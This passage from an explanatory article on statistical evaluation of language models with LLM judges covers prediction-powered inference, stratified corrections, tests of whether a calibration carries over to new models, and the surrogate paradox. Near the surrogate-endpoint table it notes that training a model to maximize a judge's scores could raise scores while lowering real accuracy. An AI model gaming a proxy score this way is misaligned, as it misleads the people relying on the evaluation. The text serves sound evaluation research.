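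The correction works even if the proxy is inaccurate. If the proxy overrates answers by eight points on average, a random labelled sample will also show an eight-point error on average, and subtracting that error removes the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any number of labels. But the labelled answers have to be a random sample. If experts mark only the answers that the proxy scored with low confidence, the correction reflects the proxy's error on those answers only.

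#### What a poor proxy costs

A poor proxy makes the estimate less precise, because its variance is

Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

When N is large, only the second term matters. For a judge that gives a right-or-wrong verdict, Var(y − f) equals the judge's error rate minus the square of its average bias. Human labels alone have a variance of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) per label. If 90% of answers are correct, that variance is 0.09. An unbiased judge that is wrong 12% of the time has a variance of 0.12, so using it makes the estimate less precise than using human labels alone.

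A later version called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by multiplying f by a weight that falls to zero when the proxy is uninformative. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight and a large N,

labels needed with the proxy / labels needed without it ≈ 1 − r²

where r is the correlation between proxy and label. Halving the labels therefore takes a correlation of 0.71. In the masked-failure example, r is 0.34 on easy questions and −0.17 on hard ones, so confidence saves 12% of the labels in the first stratum and 3% in the second. Without the weight, and with high confidence counted as 1 and low as 0, the hard stratum would need 2.6 times as many labels as it would with no proxy.

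#### The stratified version

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the method within each stratum and add up the results:

estimate = Σₖ wₖ × [λₖ × (mean f over all responses in k) + (mean of y − λₖf over labelled responses in k)]

Here wₖ is the stratum's share of all responses and λₖ is the weight given to the proxy in that stratum. A judge that overrates answers in one domain and underrates them in another gets a separate correction in each. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with large samples and labels divided among strata in proportion to their size, stratifying never makes the estimate less precise. It makes the estimate more precise unless average accuracy and average score are both the same in every stratum. On a set of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings gave about the same precision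 as 600 would have without the judge.

Later work suggests that most of this gain comes from the sampling. After Liu and colleagues divided responses into ten bands by score, even the best possible linear correction lowered the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Corrections fitted from real labels often didn't help. On human preference data, fitting a separate correction for each band raised the error by 3% to 9%, while sharing one correction across bands raised it by at most 1%. They recommend starting with plain averages of human labels, sampled in proportion to the size of each band. They also warn against using a pilot round to decide how many labels each band gets and then pooling all the labels as if they were one sample. In their tests, nominal 95% intervals calculated that way contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

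Both studies formed their strata from the judge's own scores, as did *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Such strata are suitable for estimating an average, but validating a proxy requires strata based on domain or difficulty, because even a good proxy has an AUROC close to 0.5 within a narrow band of its own scores.

A precise accuracy estimate does not validate the proxy either. In the masked-failure example, the method would correctly estimate accuracy in the hard stratum, but confidence there would still tend to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which would mislead anyone using it to find errors.

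### Testing whether a calibration carries over

Evaluators often fit a calibration on one model's answers and reuse it for other models. Landesberg and Narayan propose a test of whether that is safe. The evaluator fits a function that turns judge scores into expected labels, collects 50 to 200 labels for each new model, and tests whether the average difference between the actual and expected labels is zero.

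Landesberg and Narayan tried this on their Chatbot Arena benchmark, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. A calibration fitted on one Llama configuration passed for a second run of the same configuration, for a different system prompt and for a larger model. It failed for a configuration told to be unhelpful, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In such a case, they would report an absolute score only if the evaluator recalibrates. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

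Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test often misses small errors. If y − f has a standard deviation of 0.4, 50 labels give an 80% chance of detecting an error of 16 points, and 200 labels give the same chance of detecting an error of 8 points.

A test of the average can also miss large errors that cancel out. Suppose an evaluator calibrates confidence on the whole masked-failure test, so that high confidence maps to 89% and low confidence to 64%.

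| Stratum | Calibrated estimate of accuracy | True accuracy | Average of y − f (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% of questions) | 84% | 89% | +6 |
| Hard (10% of questions) | 79% | 26% | −53 |
| All | 83% | 83% | 0 |

The calibration passes the test overall with no error, but it overrates the hard answers by 53 points. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest checking the errors within tenths of the score range. That check would miss the problem here because the calibration is exact at both levels of confidence, so the evaluator has to run the test in each stratum.

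A change in accuracy alone can bias a calibration's estimates. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on chatbot comparisons where about half the labels were positive. When they fitted calibrations on samples with 30% or 70% positive labels, the estimates were off by 0.14 toward the sample's share. Moving from easy to hard questions is the same kind of shift. An older method, which corrects for the judge's false positive and false negative rates, had a bias that stayed below 0.007. But its intervals were nine times as wide in their main comparison. It also assumes that these rates are the same in both samples, which is doubtful when the new questions are harder.

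### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, because the outcome that matters takes years to observe. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the strict condition that once the surrogate's value is known, the real outcome must not depend on which treatment the patient had. For a quality proxy, this means answers with the same score must be equally likely to be correct, whichever model wrote them.

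Correlation is not enough to guarantee this. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, but some drugs that suppressed them turned out to increase deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it is easy to reproduce with a judge's scores:

| Model | Share of answers with a high score | Accuracy, high score | Accuracy, low score | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
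| Old | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| New | 80% | 70% | 30% | 62% |

The new model gets more high scores than the old one but is less accurate, even though a high score predicts a correct answer in both models. Training a model to maximize the judge's scores could have this effect. Prentice's condition fails because high-scoring answers are correct 90% of the time for one model and 70% for the other.

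Landesberg and Narayan's test requires only that the calibration's errors average zero for the new model, which is a weaker condition than Prentice's. Passing it is enough to estimate the model's mean quality, but not to trust the score on a particular answer or stratum.

### Where only expert labels will do

Recalibration changes the probability of correctness assigned to each score, but it cannot make a score rank correct answers above incorrect ones if the score carries no information about correctness. In a stratum where 15% of answers are correct, the best calibration of such a score assigns 15% to every answer. The more elaborate corrections tried on MedXpertQA did not help either.

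When the AUROC is below 0.5, reversing the score raises it above 0.5, from 0.41 to 0.59 in the masked-failure example. But the interval from 100 labels includes 0.5, so the evaluator would need fresh labels to confirm that the score really ranks responses in the wrong order, and more labels whenever the model or the questions changed.

In strata where the proxy fails, experts have to label the answers themselves. A random sample is enough if the evaluator only wants to know the accuracy, since 100 labels on the hard questions would estimate it to within about nine percentage points. To catch individual errors, experts have to check every answer that matters. In a small stratum, this may take only a few more labels than validating the proxy. An evaluator with only 100 hard answers would need about 84 labels to find out whether confidence is a useful proxy for them, and could label the other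 16 and do without the proxy.
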